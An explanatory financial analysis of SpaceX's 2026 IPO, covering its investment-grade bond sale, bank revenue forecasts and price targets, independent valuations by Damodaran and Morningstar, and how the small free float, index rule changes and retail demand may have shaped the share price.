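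The credit ratings show how little the loan depended on AI succeeding. Moody's rated SpaceX Baa1 and Fitch gave the equivalent BBB+, two steps above the lowest investment grade, while S&P went one step lower with BBB. Moody's described Starlink as the main source of cash and the AI buildout as a constraint on the rating, according to *SpaceX lands investment-grade credit ratings as shares tumble from record high* (Mealha, 2026). Moody's also used its method for rating telecoms companies, according to *SpaceX, Adding It Up* (capefearadvisors).

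Lenders were also protected by SpaceX's $100.8 billion in cash and similar assets on 19 June, according to Axios' *After $86 billion IPO, SpaceX to borrow $20 billion* (2026). If returns from AI were disappointing, SpaceX could cut its investment or sell more shares to pay its debts, so a lender could buy the bonds even while expecting the AI spending to fail.

Even so, lenders were taking a risk. Ross Pamphilon of Impax Asset Management, who was considering the SpaceX bonds, said they required "a bit of a leap of faith". Advisor Perspectives reported that S&P expected SpaceX to burn cash until 2030 and its net debt, including leases, to rise from almost nothing to $132 billion in 2028. When Moody's first gave Nvidia the same Baa1 rating almost a decade earlier, the chipmaker had little debt and was producing more than $1 billion of spare cash a year.

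Lenders charged only a little for that risk. The premium on the ten-year bonds was about 0.4 percentage points above the average for similarly rated debt, which costs SpaceX an extra $24 million a year on $6 billion. Demand was strongest for the bonds due in 2031, which are least exposed to how AI turns out.

The sale shows that a company spending heavily on AI can borrow large sums when it also has a profitable business and a lot of cash. But only about $5 billion of the proceeds was for new uses, and the rest replaced the bridge loan.

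### What the banks forecast

Investors also heard a case that the losses would lead to enormous revenue. Goldman Sachs, the lead underwriter, forecast $474 billion in 2030, Reuters reported, citing the Financial Times. Morgan Stanley's figure was near $330 billion, according to Stockopedia's *Morgan Stanley expects SpaceX revenue to hit $3.4 trillion in 2040*. SpaceX's revenue in 2025 was $18.7 billion, so the growth needed in each of the next five years is

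Goldman Sachs: (474 ÷ 18.7)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 91%

Morgan Stanley: (330 ÷ 18.7)^(1/5) − 1 ≈ 78%

Outlook Business reported that another investment bank, Evercore ISI, forecast SpaceX revenue of more than $1 trillion in 2031. To reach that, revenue would have to grow by at least 94% a year for six years. It grew by 33% in 2025, and at that rate it would be about $78 billion in 2030.

Growth has since sped up. Revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was 91.9% higher than a year earlier and 14.6% above what analysts expected, according to *SpaceX postQ* (Patra and Kapadia, 2026). This matches the pace Goldman's forecast requires and supports the banks' case. But Goldman expected AI revenue of $15.6 billion in 2026, $34.5 billion in 2027 and about $322 billion in 2030. Nine-tenths of that growth comes after 2027, when AI revenue would have to more than double three years in a row, so a good 2026 is weak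 evidence that the forecast will be met. Morningstar (2026), which was not selling the shares, expected total revenue of only $178 billion in 2035.

The forecasts also depend on investors providing much more money. In the notes that the banks published in July, cash from satellite services falls far short of covering SpaceX's spending, although Bank of America's analysts described a "powerful flywheel" in which rockets support those services and the services pay for more infrastructure. Morgan Stanley expected SpaceX to need about $84 billion of outside capital a year from 2027 to 2034, according to Axios' *Why Wall Street is bullish on SpaceX* (2026). That totals about $672 billion, which is close to another record IPO every year for eight years. Goldman expected SpaceX to borrow about $270 billion between 2026 and 2030, including the June bonds, before its operations began to cover its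 spending at the end of that period.

The IPO raised only a small part of the money the banks forecast SpaceX would need. Morgan Stanley listed SpaceX's ability to raise the rest among the greatest risks to its forecast.

### The July price targets

Analysts at the underwriting banks published their first opinions on the shares in early July, mostly on the 7th, after a customary 25-day quiet period. According to Tully (2026), in *SpaceX stock falls back to earth shortly after Wall Street analysts release*, 17 of the 23 banks set a price target, which is an estimate of where the shares will trade in 12 to 18 months. The targets ranged from $190 (Stifel) to $800 (Raymond James). The median, $225, was 41% above the 6 July closing price of $160 and implied a market capitalisation of about $3 trillion.

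Supporters could take this as agreement among people who had studied the company closely. Apart from Morgan Stanley's $300 and the two extremes, all the targets fell between $200 and $250. But Jay Ritter, the IPO scholar, told Tully that the analysts seemed to take the current price and add a large percentage similar to everyone else's. "It all looks pretty mechanical," he said.

Similar targets don't prove copying, since the banks had much the same information. But if the banks had based their targets on estimates of SpaceX's business, one would expect higher revenue forecasts to go with higher targets. Of the two lead banks, Goldman had forecast $144 billion more revenue for 2030 than Morgan Stanley, yet its $205 target valued the company at over $1 trillion less (Cabili, 2026, *Goldman Sachs and Morgan Stanley split on SpaceX stock by $1 trillion*). Different views of costs, risk or the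 need for new capital could explain the gap, but then the forecasts leave a great deal to judgement.

The banks also had money at stake. They had shared about $500 million in fees from the IPO and could expect to earn more as SpaceX raised the capital their forecasts called for. Analysts also tend to rate large companies favorably. Across the 3,000 biggest in the United States, 63% of ratings are "buy" and only 4.2% are "sell", according to The Star's *SpaceX hailed as the next industrial platform* (2026). But they were unusually optimistic about SpaceX, with an average price target 58% above the market price, compared with 28% for the ten largest companies in the Nasdaq 100 index.

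Investors did not respond as though the targets were good news. On 7 July, as the notes came out, the shares fell 6.8%.

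## The case that the shares were priced far too high

Several analysts who had no part in the sale valued SpaceX beforehand at far less than the banks did. Aswath Damodaran, a finance professor at New York University, put the company at about three-quarters of the $1.77 trillion that the offer price implied, and Morningstar put it at a little under half. Both argued that the price required larger profits than SpaceX was likely to earn, though they expected investors to pay $135 and thought the shares might rise at first. If they are right, the demand in June is weak evidence that investors will go on funding AI at such prices.

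### Damodaran's model

Damodaran used a discounted cash flow model. In this method, an analyst forecasts the cash a business will have left each year after costs and investment, then reduces each amount according to how far in the future it is. The rate of reduction, called the cost of capital or discount rate, is the yearly return investors require for taking the risk. At the 8.37% rate Damodaran used in June, $100 arriving in ten years is worth about $45 today.

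Damodaran made a first estimate in *To Trillion(s) and Beyond* in April, before SpaceX had published any accounts. He valued each business separately because each faces different competition. He expected the launch market to reach $100 billion in 2036, with SpaceX holding 70% of it, and satellite internet to grow about tenfold to $160 billion, with Starlink holding 75%. For xAI he assumed $80 billion of revenue, mostly from consumers. He added $50 billion for undeveloped opportunities such as space travel. The total was $1.22 trillion.

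In *Revisiting the SpaceX Valuation*, written after he read the prospectus, Damodaran raised the profit margin he expected from launches. He also doubled his AI revenue target, because the agreement with Cursor suggested that SpaceX wanted business customers as well as consumers. But he cut his expected AI margin from 45% to 25%, because competition and the cost of running AI models had already reduced the segment's margins in 2025 and he expected both pressures to last.

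| Business | Revenue, 2036 | Operating margin | Operating profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Launch | $70 billion | 45% | $31.5 billion |
| Starlink | $120 billion | 60% | $72 billion |
| AI | $160 billion | 25% | $40 billion |
| Possible new businesses | $50 billion | 30% | $15 billion |
| Total | $400 billion | 40% | $158.5 billion |

Profit in the table is his revenue figure multiplied by his margin, and the figures for new businesses are his April numbers. The two AI changes nearly cancel out, because a 45% margin on $80 billion of revenue gives $36 billion of profit and a 25% margin on $160 billion gives $40 billion. The bigger AI business would also need far more spending on chips and data centres. The value of SpaceX's operations therefore barely moved, and adding $75 billion of cash from the IPO brought the total to about $1.3 trillion, or $100 a share.

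This forecast still assumes large growth in AI revenue. Revenue of $160 billion would be 50 times the AI segment's 2025 revenue, and 4% to 5% of the $3 trillion to $4 trillion that Damodaran thinks businesses might spend on AI. But he rejected SpaceX's own estimate of a $26.5 trillion AI market, which he said "borders on fantasy".

Damodaran also uses a cost of capital close to the median for American companies, which looks low for a company with SpaceX's losses. He argues that much of the risk is specific to SpaceX, so investors who own many different shares can spread it, and that surprises could be good as well as bad. In April he ran his model 10,000 times with varying assumptions. The median result was $1.29 trillion, and both $1.75 trillion and $2 trillion fell within the range, though a buyer at those prices would have little left to gain.

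The research firm Cape Fear Advisors thinks he was too generous in leaving SpaceX's probability of failure at zero in his model. Before their IPOs, he had given Uber 5%, Airbnb 10% and WeWork 20%. He also gave Tesla 20% in 2019, when it had heavy debts, and reduced that to zero only once the company was making money and had more cash than debt due. SpaceX still depends on outside capital, so giving it zero is inconsistent with his earlier valuations, but correcting this changes little. Each percentage point lowers the value of SpaceX's operations by about $6.1 billion, so using Airbnb's 10% would lower it by 5%.

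### Morningstar's three scenarios

Morningstar's *When Unicorns Fly* (2026), dated 2 June, values SpaceX at $780 billion, with $611 billion from launch and Starlink and $170 billion from AI. The analysts expected 2035 revenue of $18 billion from launches and about $80 billion from Starlink, together roughly half of what Damodaran expected from the two businesses for 2036. Much of the gap between the two valuations therefore comes from rockets and satellites, where SpaceX has a long record, rather than from AI.

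Morningstar wrote three scenarios for AI and gave each a probability. The scenarios differ mainly in how well data centres in orbit work. *One Small Step for SpaceX, One Giant Leap of Faith for Investors* (Owens, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) updated the figures on 8 June, after SpaceX had announced its price.

| Scenario | Probability | Orbital data centres | AI revenue, 2035 | Value of AI business | Value per SpaceX share |
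|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moonshot | 7% | Supply a fifth of AI computing by 2040 | $253 billion | $1,370 billion | $154 |
| Minimum viable product | 50% | Supply about 4% | $75 billion | $284 billion | $70 |
| No Go | 43% | SpaceX gives up around 2028 | $8 billion | −$82 billion | $41 |

The forecasts of computing supply leave out Russia and China. Weighting each AI value by its probability gives, in billions of dollars:

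0.07 × 1,370 + 0.50 × 284 + 0.43 × (−82) ≈ 203

Including the cash from the IPO, Morningstar estimated that SpaceX was worth $63 a share, or about $830 billion. It valued AI slightly higher than it had six days earlier, and launch and Starlink lower.

The often-quoted best case of $1.97 trillion comes from the Moonshot scenario, which requires some 59,000 computing satellites in orbit by 2035. All three scenarios, including the No Go scenario behind the $41 figure, also assume that by then SpaceX will have finished Starship, will fly it almost daily and will be able to reuse most of each rocket.

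The 7% probability for Moonshot is a judgement and could reasonably be higher. Raising it to 30%, and lowering No Go by the same 23 percentage points, would add only about $26 a share, for a total near $89. To reach $135, Owens and colleagues had to give Moonshot a probability of 77% and rule out No Go.

A better objection is that the scenarios leave little room for success in AI on the ground. Morningstar did not consider Grok a leading model, and none of the outcomes it tried for Grok changed the total much. It reasoned that customers can easily switch. A company that builds software on one AI model can usually replace it with another by changing the code that sends the questions, so an AI developer keeps its customers only while its model is among the best. If Grok or Cursor did win many loyal business customers, the AI business could be worth much more than Morningstar's estimate, even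 with no data centres in orbit.

### How much of the price depended on AI

Morningstar values launch, Starlink and net cash at about $46 a share. The other $89 of the offer price, or 66%, had to come from AI or from more distant projects, such as Mars colonies. *Top analyst* (Osmonbekov, 2026) reports a similar estimate from Keith Snyder, an analyst at the research firm CFRA, who separately put AI at 71% of SpaceX's valuation. Even when he assumed "almost comical growth for AI", Snyder could not quite reach the company's market value at the time, $2 trillion.

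Grok's position in June gave investors reason to doubt the share price. About 1.6% of its roughly 117 million users paid, compared with roughly 5% of ChatGPT users in 2025. According to the spending tracker Ramp, 3% of businesses had adopted xAI's products, compared with 40% each for OpenAI and Anthropic.

Jim Chanos, the investor who predicted the collapse of the energy company Enron, argued that SpaceX was moving into a worse business by renting its chips to Anthropic and Google instead of concentrating on better models. This made it what the industry calls a neocloud. Mac and Isaac, in *Is SpaceX worth $1.77 trillion?*, quote him calling this a "commodity business", in which customers choose on price because every seller offers much the same thing. Neoclouds buy most of their chips from Nvidia, and the chips lose value quickly. Sen and Biswas reported that Chanos put the return on capital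 invested in data centres in the low single digits and said neoclouds should not trade at higher multiples than the chipmakers that supply them.

The prices in the contracts SpaceX had just signed do not look like commodity prices. Anthropic agreed to pay about $15 billion a year to use some 220,000 chips, or about $68,000 per chip per year. But chips were scarce in 2026, and Chanos's argument is about what happens once many more data centres have opened. He will be right if SpaceX has to accept much lower rents when these contracts end, but not if computing stays scarce or SpaceX can build more cheaply than its rivals.

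Chanos is a short seller, who borrows shares and sells them in the hope of buying them back for less. He had a professional interest in finding overpriced companies, but he did not commit to betting against SpaceX. He said he would first need to see the price at which it traded, according to Hedge Fund Alpha. Short sellers had lost $27 billion on Tesla since 2021, so they had reason to be careful with Musk's companies even when they thought the price absurd.

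Michael Burry, who became famous for predicting the 2008 financial crisis, wrote in May that nothing in the prospectus suggested SpaceX was worth even $1 trillion. He said any rise after the IPO would be on "hype and technicals", where "technicals" means trading that has little to do with how a business is doing. Burry could be right even if AI is worth almost $389 billion, provided launch and Starlink are worth the $611 billion that Morningstar first gave them. But his claim is much harder to accept alongside Damodaran's forecasts for rockets and satellites.

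Cape Fear Advisors valued SpaceX's AI position at $200 billion to $500 billion at most. The firm compared xAI with the leaders in each part of the AI market. Google dominated advertising-funded AI, while Anthropic and OpenAI were earning tens of billions of dollars a year from businesses, compared with about $500 million for xAI. The firm thought SpaceX's best prospects were in defence. Its estimate is higher than Morningstar's, but adding it to Morningstar's $611 billion for SpaceX's other businesses gives only $0.8 trillion to $1.1 trillion.

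Cape Fear Advisors also questioned whether SpaceX could afford to pursue the markets it described to investors. In *SpaceX's $28,500,000,000,000 TAM*, the firm estimated that winning even modest shares of those markets would take $850 billion to $900 billion of investment by 2030, while SpaceX had disclosed $200 billion to $275 billion of funding. Morgan Stanley's forecast also relied on outside capital, but the two sides disagree about what that capital will earn.

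### Price-to-sales

Many critics used a simpler measure than a cash flow model. The price-to-sales multiple is a company's market capitalisation divided by its revenue over a year. Investors use it for companies without profits, because the more familiar comparison of price with earnings has no meaning when earnings are negative. At the offer price, in billions of dollars, it was

1,765 ÷ 18.67 ≈ 94.5.

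Published figures range from 67 to 112, mostly because people divided different numbers.

| Multiple | Value of SpaceX used | Revenue used |
|---|---|---|
| 67 | $1.25 trillion, from the February merger | $18.7 billion |
| 94 | $1.75 trillion, the offer valuation rounded down | $18.7 billion |
| 105 | $1.96 trillion, or about $150 a share | $18.7 billion |
| 112 | $1.75 trillion | $15.6 billion |

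Some reports gave 67 as the multiple at the offer price, but that figure matches only the February valuation. Fortune's figure of 105 dates from July, by which time the shares had traded well above $135. The figure of 112 comes from Damodaran's April article, which used an early revenue estimate that left out nearly all of the AI segment. Chanos's "90 times" seems to be a round number.

These multiples are all very high. According to Owens and colleagues, Microsoft went public at a multiple of 4, Google at 12, Tesla at 17, Amazon at 18 and Meta (then Facebook) at 22. Chanos thought 10 to 15 was normal for a business with real near-term earnings. At 10 to 15 times its 2025 revenue, SpaceX would be worth $187 billion to $280 billion, less than half of what even Morningstar thought launch and Starlink were worth.

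That result shows a weakness of the measure, which doesn't account for how fast revenue is growing or how much of it will become profit. If a company triples its sales and its share price doesn't change, its multiple falls by two-thirds. Damodaran called it "lazy and unconvincing" to reject SpaceX merely because it loses money or trades at a high multiple of revenue, although he too thought the shares were overpriced. A multiple of 94 is better treated as a measure of how much growth buyers had already paid for.

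### What SpaceX would have to earn by 2035

One can work out that growth by running a valuation backwards, starting with the price and asking what profits would justify it. Suppose that an investor wants a return of 9.3% a year, the rate Morningstar used, and that SpaceX pays no dividends. The end of 2035 is nine and a half years after the IPO, so by then the company would have to be worth

$1.77 trillion × 1.093^9.5 ≈ $4.12 trillion.

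Suppose also that SpaceX has become a mature company by 2035, trading at 25 times its yearly profit after tax, and that it pays tax at 25%. It would then need

profit after tax: $4.12 trillion ÷ 25 ≈ $165 billion

operating profit: $165 billion ÷ 0.75 ≈ $220 billion

The revenue required depends on how much of each dollar SpaceX keeps as operating profit.

| Operating margin in 2035 | Revenue needed | Growth needed each year from 2025 |
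|---|---|---|
| 20% | $1,100 billion | 50% |
| 30% | $730 billion | 44% |
| 45% | $490 billion | 39% |

The 45% margin matches Morningstar's middle scenario, in which SpaceX earns an operating profit of $80 billion on revenue of $178 billion. Damodaran's figures imply an operating profit of about $158 billion a year later. When SpaceX went public, Alphabet, the most profitable company in the S&P 500, had earned $160 billion after tax in its latest four quarters. A buyer at $135 who wanted an ordinary return was counting on SpaceX, which was losing money, to match that within ten years.

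The $220 billion figure depends heavily on the assumption that investors will pay 25 times earnings in 2035. If they still expected rapid growth then and paid 40 times earnings, an operating profit of about $137 billion would be enough, which is less than Damodaran forecast. At 20 times earnings, SpaceX would need $275 billion. The discount rate matters less, since Damodaran's lower rate of 8.37% would only reduce the $220 billion to about $203 billion.

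The calculation also assumes that SpaceX issues no new shares. If it increased the number of shares by 10% to pay for data centres or acquisitions, each existing share would represent a smaller part of the company, and the operating profit needed would rise to about $242 billion. SpaceX has since used its right to buy Cursor with new shares. Morningstar's *SpaceX*, a note on that purchase, lowered the estimate of fair value from $63 to $62 a share.

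David Trainer, who runs the research firm New Constructs, did his own reverse valuation before the sale and found that SpaceX would need stronger financial results to justify its price. Tully (2026), in *Top analyst has harsh words for SpaceX debut*, reports that Trainer concluded a $1.75 trillion valuation required revenue of $1.1 trillion and net profit of $248 billion. No company in the S&P 500 had reached either figure.

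### The contracts signed before the sale

Supporters of the price replied that these models were out of date by the time the shares sold. On 5 June Google agreed to pay SpaceX $920 million a month for computing. At full rates, the Google and Anthropic contracts would bring in about $26 billion a year, more than SpaceX's total revenue in 2025. Adding that $26 billion to 2025 revenue cuts the price-to-sales multiple from 94 to about 39.

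The reply is only partly right about what the valuers knew. The prospectus disclosed the Anthropic contract, and both Damodaran and Morningstar took it into account. Damodaran finished his June valuation before the Google deal. Morningstar updated its forecast three days after the deal but may not have included the full amount. It forecast AI revenue of $23 billion to $24 billion in 2027, less than the two contracts alone would pay at full rates.

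Even so, the missing revenue is too small to close the gap. The Anthropic contract runs for up to three years and Google's until 2029, so together they could bring in roughly $80 billion at most, before the cost of power, staff and chips. The offer price was about $470 billion above Damodaran's valuation and $940 billion above Morningstar's. Both contracts can be ended on 90 days' notice. They could support a much higher valuation only if they are a sign that customers will keep renting from SpaceX long after 2029, on a larger scale and at good prices.

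Damodaran had lowered his growth forecasts for the first few years, which now looks too cautious because SpaceX's revenue nearly doubled in the second quarter. He correctly predicted that the company would pursue business customers, which it did by buying Cursor.

Strong sales in 2026 can't settle the argument over the share price, because even in its No Go scenario Morningstar forecast $15.7 billion of AI revenue for that year, nearly as much as Goldman did. For 2030, Morningstar forecast $19 billion in its middle scenario and $32 billion in its Moonshot scenario, at most a tenth of Goldman's figure. Morningstar did not expect to learn before 2028 whether Starship could fly again quickly after landing or whether computing in orbit could compete with data centres on the ground.

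## The case that scarce shares and index rules distorted the demand

Damodaran and Morningstar both acknowledged that overpriced shares might still rise at first. A share price depends partly on how many shares are for sale and who has to buy them, and some critics thought these two factors explained most of what happened in June. In their view, the price reflected how SpaceX and its banks had structured the sale and was little evidence of what investors thought of AI.

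The critics pointed to a small free float, index funds that had to buy, a large allotment to small investors, and penalties for buyers who sold quickly.

### A free float of 5%

SpaceX needed buyers for only $86 billion of shares to reach a $1.77 trillion valuation, because lock-ups kept most of the rest off the market. The buyers could therefore be those who valued the company most highly. Someone who thought the shares were worth $63 could decline to buy, but to push the price down they would have to borrow shares and sell them. A small float leaves fewer shares to borrow.

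The order book gives a rough idea of how much this mattered. Investors ordered about $350 billion of shares at $135. Selling 10% of the company at that price would have required $177 billion, so about half of those orders would have had to be genuine. Selling 20% would have required $353 billion, slightly more than the total orders. Because investors heavily inflate their orders in popular IPOs, SpaceX probably could not have sold 20% of the company at $135.

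Hong, Scheinkman and Xiong modelled this situation in *Asset Float and Speculative Bubbles* (2006), with the internet shares of the late 1990s in mind. In their model, investors disagree about a company, can't easily bet against it, and trade a float that lock-ups keep small. Optimists set the price, and they will pay more than they think the company is worth because they hope to resell to someone even more optimistic. A smaller float produces a larger bubble, and the price drops when the lock-ups end.

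SpaceX fits the model less well than the 5% figure suggests. The model depends on the size of the float relative to the money that optimists can put at risk, and SpaceX's float was small only as a percentage of the company. It was worth $109.2 billion on 18 June, according to Morningstar Indexes' *SpaceX Lands in Morningstar Market Indexes* (2026), which made SpaceX the 106th largest holding in an index of the whole US market. Many internet companies of the 1990s sold less than $100 million of shares. A few enthusiasts could set the price of a company that size, but it would take a great many to buy $86 billion of shares.

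### What the index providers changed

Once a company joins an index, the funds that track the index have to buy the company's shares regardless of price. Under the rules in force at the start of 2026, several large indexes would have kept SpaceX out for months because it was newly listed or because its float was under 10%. Most of the companies that run these indexes changed their rules before the debut.

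| Index | Change in 2026 | SpaceX joined | What sets its weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nasdaq-100 | Entry after 15 trading days for very large companies; no minimum float | 7 July | Three times the free float, up to full listed value |
| CRSP US Total Market | A float worth enough in dollars can replace the percentage test | 22 June | Free float |
| Russell 1000 | Entry after five trading days for large companies | Late June | Free float |
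| S&P Total Market | A float worth enough in dollars can replace the 10% minimum | June | Free float |
| S&P 500 | None | Not eligible | Free float |

The Nasdaq-100 holds the 100 largest non-financial companies on the Nasdaq exchange. A new company used to wait at least three months, and usually until the yearly review, unless it replaced a departing member. In February Nasdaq (2026) proposed to admit a new company after 15 trading days if its total value ranked it among the top 40 members.

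The treatment of small floats caused more argument. Under the old method, a company with a free float below 10% could not join the index, and one above 10% counted at the full value of its listed shares. The new method counts either that full value or three times the value of the free float, whichever is less. Nasdaq first proposed a multiplier of five and cut it to three after hearing from investors, according to its summary of the responses (Nasdaq, 2026).

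Nasdaq describes this method as more cautious than the old one. That is true for a company with a float of 15%, because the index used to count all of its listed shares and now counts 45% of them. But the new method was less cautious for SpaceX, whose float was about 5% of all its shares, or under 9% of its Class A shares. The old minimum would have kept it out of the index.

A later Nasdaq Q&A (2026) gives an example to show that funds would not run out of shares to buy. A company worth $1 trillion sells 6% of itself, or $60 billion. The index counts the company at $180 billion, which gives it a weight of about 1%. Funds with $600 billion then buy $6 billion of shares, or 10% of the $60 billion sold.

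SpaceX came out almost exactly the same. Products tracking the index held around $800 billion when it joined, Quartz (2026) reported, and its weight in the largest of them was 1.21% on 10 July. The float was then worth $93.6 billion, so

purchases: $800 billion × 1.21% ≈ $9.7 billion

share of the float: 9.7 ÷ 93.6 ≈ 10%

Without the multiplier, both figures would have been roughly a third as large.

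Professional investors mostly supported the faster entry. Several individuals objected, in what Nasdaq called nearly identical wording. *Letter Type B*, a form letter that members of the public sent to the SEC, argued that the three-month wait gave the market time to find a fair price before index funds bought. Nasdaq answered that the market needs less time to price huge, well-known companies because their shares trade so heavily. Nasdaq also had a commercial interest, because it competes with the New York Stock Exchange for listings. Reuters reported in March that SpaceX wanted early entry to the Nasdaq-100 as a condition of listing on Nasdaq.

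CRSP's indexes matter because Vanguard's largest fund follows one of them. Their five-day entry rule dates from 2011, so SpaceX did not prompt it, but the float test is new. From 27 April, a company that floated only a small percentage of its shares could join if those shares were worth enough. CRSP (2026) put the threshold at about $3.3 billion on December 2025 figures, and SpaceX's float was worth 33 times that.

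Morningstar, which bought CRSP in February, said in *Big IPO Energy* (Morningstar Indexes, 2026) that the change was "principles-based, not event-driven". But when it consulted investors that same month on a similar change to another family of indexes, it gave SpaceX as its example of a company that the 10% rule would exclude (Morningstar Indexes, 2026). SpaceX may therefore have influenced the timing of the change, even if the change rests on a principle.

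Yoshimoto and McCarthy of FTSE Russell write in *Faster large-cap entry to the Russell* that the expected listings of SpaceX, OpenAI and Anthropic led the firm to consult its clients. From 26 May, a large newcomer could join the Russell indexes after five trading days. The firm kept its requirement that the public hold at least 5% of a company's shares and 5% of its votes, but a FTSE Russell notice makes an exception for companies that fall short because of lock-ups, if they will meet both minimums when those lock-ups end within 12 months. SpaceX seems to have needed the exception, because the shares it sold carried only about 1% of the votes. William Blair, an investment firm, expected SpaceX to join in the regular June update instead of on day five, because the two dates were close.

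### The S&P 500's refusal

More money follows the S&P 500 than any of these. According to Bloomberg Intelligence figures in Quartz (2026), about $7.5 trillion tracks it directly, and a quick admission would have forced $14 billion of purchases.

On 4 June S&P Dow Jones Indices (2026) announced that it would make no exceptions for size. A company must still have traded for 12 months and have a float of at least 10%. It must also have made a profit in its latest quarter and over its latest four quarters combined. A company can therefore qualify despite a loss in one of the earlier quarters, contrary to some accounts that all four must be profitable.

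S&P's decision not to shorten its 12-month wait made little difference to demand in June. Even the six-month wait it had proposed would have kept SpaceX out of the index until at least December.

The 12-month rule makes SpaceX ineligible until June 2027, whatever it earns. By then the $4.3 billion loss from the first quarter of 2026 will have dropped out of the four-quarter total, which will make the profit test easier to pass. But analysts at Evercore ISI did not expect a profitable year before 2027, according to Bloomberg's *SpaceX and Other Mega IPOs May Wait Years* (2026). S&P's committee may still admit a company that fails the tests if it issues shares to buy a company already in S&P's main indexes. SpaceX's purchase of Cursor doesn't count because Cursor was private, but a merger with Tesla, Musk's car company, could.

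### How much the index funds bought

Scott Galloway, a marketing professor at New York University, gave the best-known estimate of forced buying on the podcast *Pivot* on the day of the debut. A summary by StationLM (2026) gives it as $30 billion to $50 billion, enough in the hosts' view to lift the first day's price by 10% or more. Compared with the $75 billion of shares in the original sale, that is

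30 ÷ 75 = 40%

50 ÷ 75 ≈ 67%

If index funds had needed to buy between two-fifths and two-thirds of the tradable shares within a few weeks, they could have driven the price to almost any level.

On the same day, The New York Times calculated that someone with $50,000 in a fund covering the whole US market would own about $57 of SpaceX, or 0.11% of their savings. This is a share of a saver's account, while the earlier figure is a share of SpaceX's float. Both can be true because a tiny percentage of a very large fund is a lot of money. Vanguard's Total Stock Market fund had $2.3 trillion, so its 0.14% holding in SpaceX came to $3.2 billion.

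Both could be right in principle, but total-market funds can't produce anything like $30 billion, because at 0.11% they would need about $26 trillion in assets. Galloway's total needed a much bigger contribution from the Nasdaq-100, where he expected SpaceX to have a weight of 4% to 6%. On $800 billion, that gives $32 billion to $48 billion, which is very nearly his range. SpaceX would have had a weight of about 5% if Nasdaq had ignored its small float, but the threefold limit reduced it to 1.21%.

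Other forecasters came closer. Dave Nadig, a specialist in exchange-traded funds (ETFs), told 24/7 Wall St. (2026) in May to expect Nasdaq trackers to buy about $7 billion of shares in a single day. An article carried by the cryptocurrency exchange MEXC cites a higher figure from SpotGamma, which models the effects of fund trading. Morningstar then counted the funds' July holdings in *The 179 ETFs That Own SpaceX*.

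| Source | Funds covered | SpaceX shares |
|---|---|---|
| Galloway, forecast | Index funds generally | $30 billion to $50 billion |
| SpotGamma, forecast | Nasdaq-100 and Russell trackers | $22 billion to $27 billion |
| Nadig, forecast | Nasdaq-100 trackers | About $7 billion |
| J.P. Morgan, forecast | Nasdaq-100 trackers | $4.3 billion |
| Morningstar, count | Two largest Nasdaq-100 ETFs | Over $7 billion |
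| Morningstar, count | All US index ETFs | $13.3 billion |

The $13.3 billion, equal to 14% of the free float, leaves out foreign funds, many pension accounts and some other trackers. Counting every Nasdaq-100 product would bring the total to about $16 billion. The holdings still left out would have to add nearly $16 billion more to reach the bottom of Galloway's range.

These numbers also weaken the idea that a small float and index buying added to each other's effect on demand. A fund that weights companies by free float aims to hold the same fraction of every company's tradable shares, so it buys less when the float is small. Vanguard's fund has $2.3 trillion in a market of roughly $69 trillion, so it holds about 3% of each company's tradable shares, and it held about 3% of SpaceX's. Only the Nasdaq multiplier departed from this rule, and it accounts for perhaps $6 billion of the purchases.

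Index funds mostly bought SpaceX on the exchange, a week or more after other investors had paid the company $135 a share, so they did not supply the money in the IPO either. Axios' *How SpaceX's arrival impacts the stock market* (2026) reported that 40 actively managed ETFs, which no index rule had required to buy the stock, held it by the day after the debut. Their stakes were small, and all the active ETFs in Morningstar's count held less than $3 billion of the stock combined.

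### What the buying did to the price

SpaceX's shares reached their high of $225 on 16 June, two days before the funds that follow CRSP's index had to buy. The shares fell 6.8% on 7 July, the company's first day in the Nasdaq-100. Index buying could explain this pattern because everyone knew the dates in advance. If enough traders bought early to sell to the funds, the price would rise before the funds bought and fall afterwards. Ordinary excitement that wore off could produce the same pattern, so the timing doesn't show which explanation is right.

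Research on index entry suggests how large the effect might be. In *Do Demand Curves for Stocks Slope Down?* (1986), Shleifer found that shares rose when S&P announced they would join the S&P 500, and kept the gain for at least ten days. Joining an index doesn't change what a company earns, so he took this as a sign that buying alone can move a price. Greenwood and Sammon found in *The Disappearing Index Effect* that the gain had since shrunk, from about 7% in the 1990s to under 1% in the 2010s. The companies they studied mostly had long trading histories and large floats, so the effect on SpaceX could well have been bigger.

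Before the IPO, finance professors disagreed about whether demand from passive investors would cause substantial overvaluation in the days after it. In a poll reported in the Clark Center's *SpaceX Takes Off*, 46% agreed that it would, 29% disagreed and 25% were uncertain, weighted by confidence. John Campbell of Harvard agreed, but only in the sense that passive demand would temporarily amplify overvaluation that active investors had caused. Haoxiang Zhu of MIT disagreed, arguing that investors outside index funds would still look for the right price.

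Campbell's version fits the numbers best. Suppose that buying 1% of the float raises the price by 1%, which is a guess, though a generous one by the standard of Greenwood and Sammon's results. Index ETFs bought 14% of the float. If investors had built all of that into the $135 they paid, the price without it would have been

$135 ÷ 1.14 ≈ $118

That is still well above Damodaran's $100 and nearly twice Morningstar's $63. Index buying may explain part of the gap, but most of it came from people who chose to own SpaceX.

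### Small investors and the penalty for selling

Robin Wigglesworth of the Financial Times was harsher about the share set aside for individuals, arguing that when an IPO gives ordinary people far more than usual, professional investors have generally refused to pay the price. He said this in a film by Eric Gardner of the non-profit newsroom More Perfect Union, broadcast by Democracy Now! on 9 June. He had called SpaceX a "bag-holder" situation, meaning that the last buyers are left with the losses.

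Events two days later count against the first part of this. Institutions alone ordered more than three times the shares on offer, enough to take them all unless most of those orders were inflated. SpaceX also sold individuals about 20% of the shares, not the 30% it had allowed for, although they had ordered several times that amount. If it had been short of institutional buyers, it would have sold as many shares to individuals as it could.

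The retail allotment probably affected the price in a different way, by leading individuals with unfilled orders to buy on the exchange. Individuals ordered more than $100 billion of shares and received at most $17 billion, leaving at least $83 billion unfilled. If only a tenth of that was real demand and moved to the exchange, these buyers would have spent about $8 billion, nearly as much as all the Nasdaq-100 trackers. Jonathan Parker of MIT told the Clark Center that he worried more about "meme-stock overvaluation" than about index funds. He was probably right about the first day, when no index fund had to buy yet.

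Brokers also discouraged customers from selling quickly. They commonly exclude customers from later offerings for a time for "flipping", which means selling IPO shares soon after the debut to collect the first gain. Several banks and brokers reportedly warned that clients with a record of flipping might get no SpaceX shares. Penalizing flippers is an old practice that helps keep a new share's price stable. It was a stronger deterrent than usual in June 2026 because customers who sold SpaceX too soon risked missing the Anthropic and OpenAI offerings.

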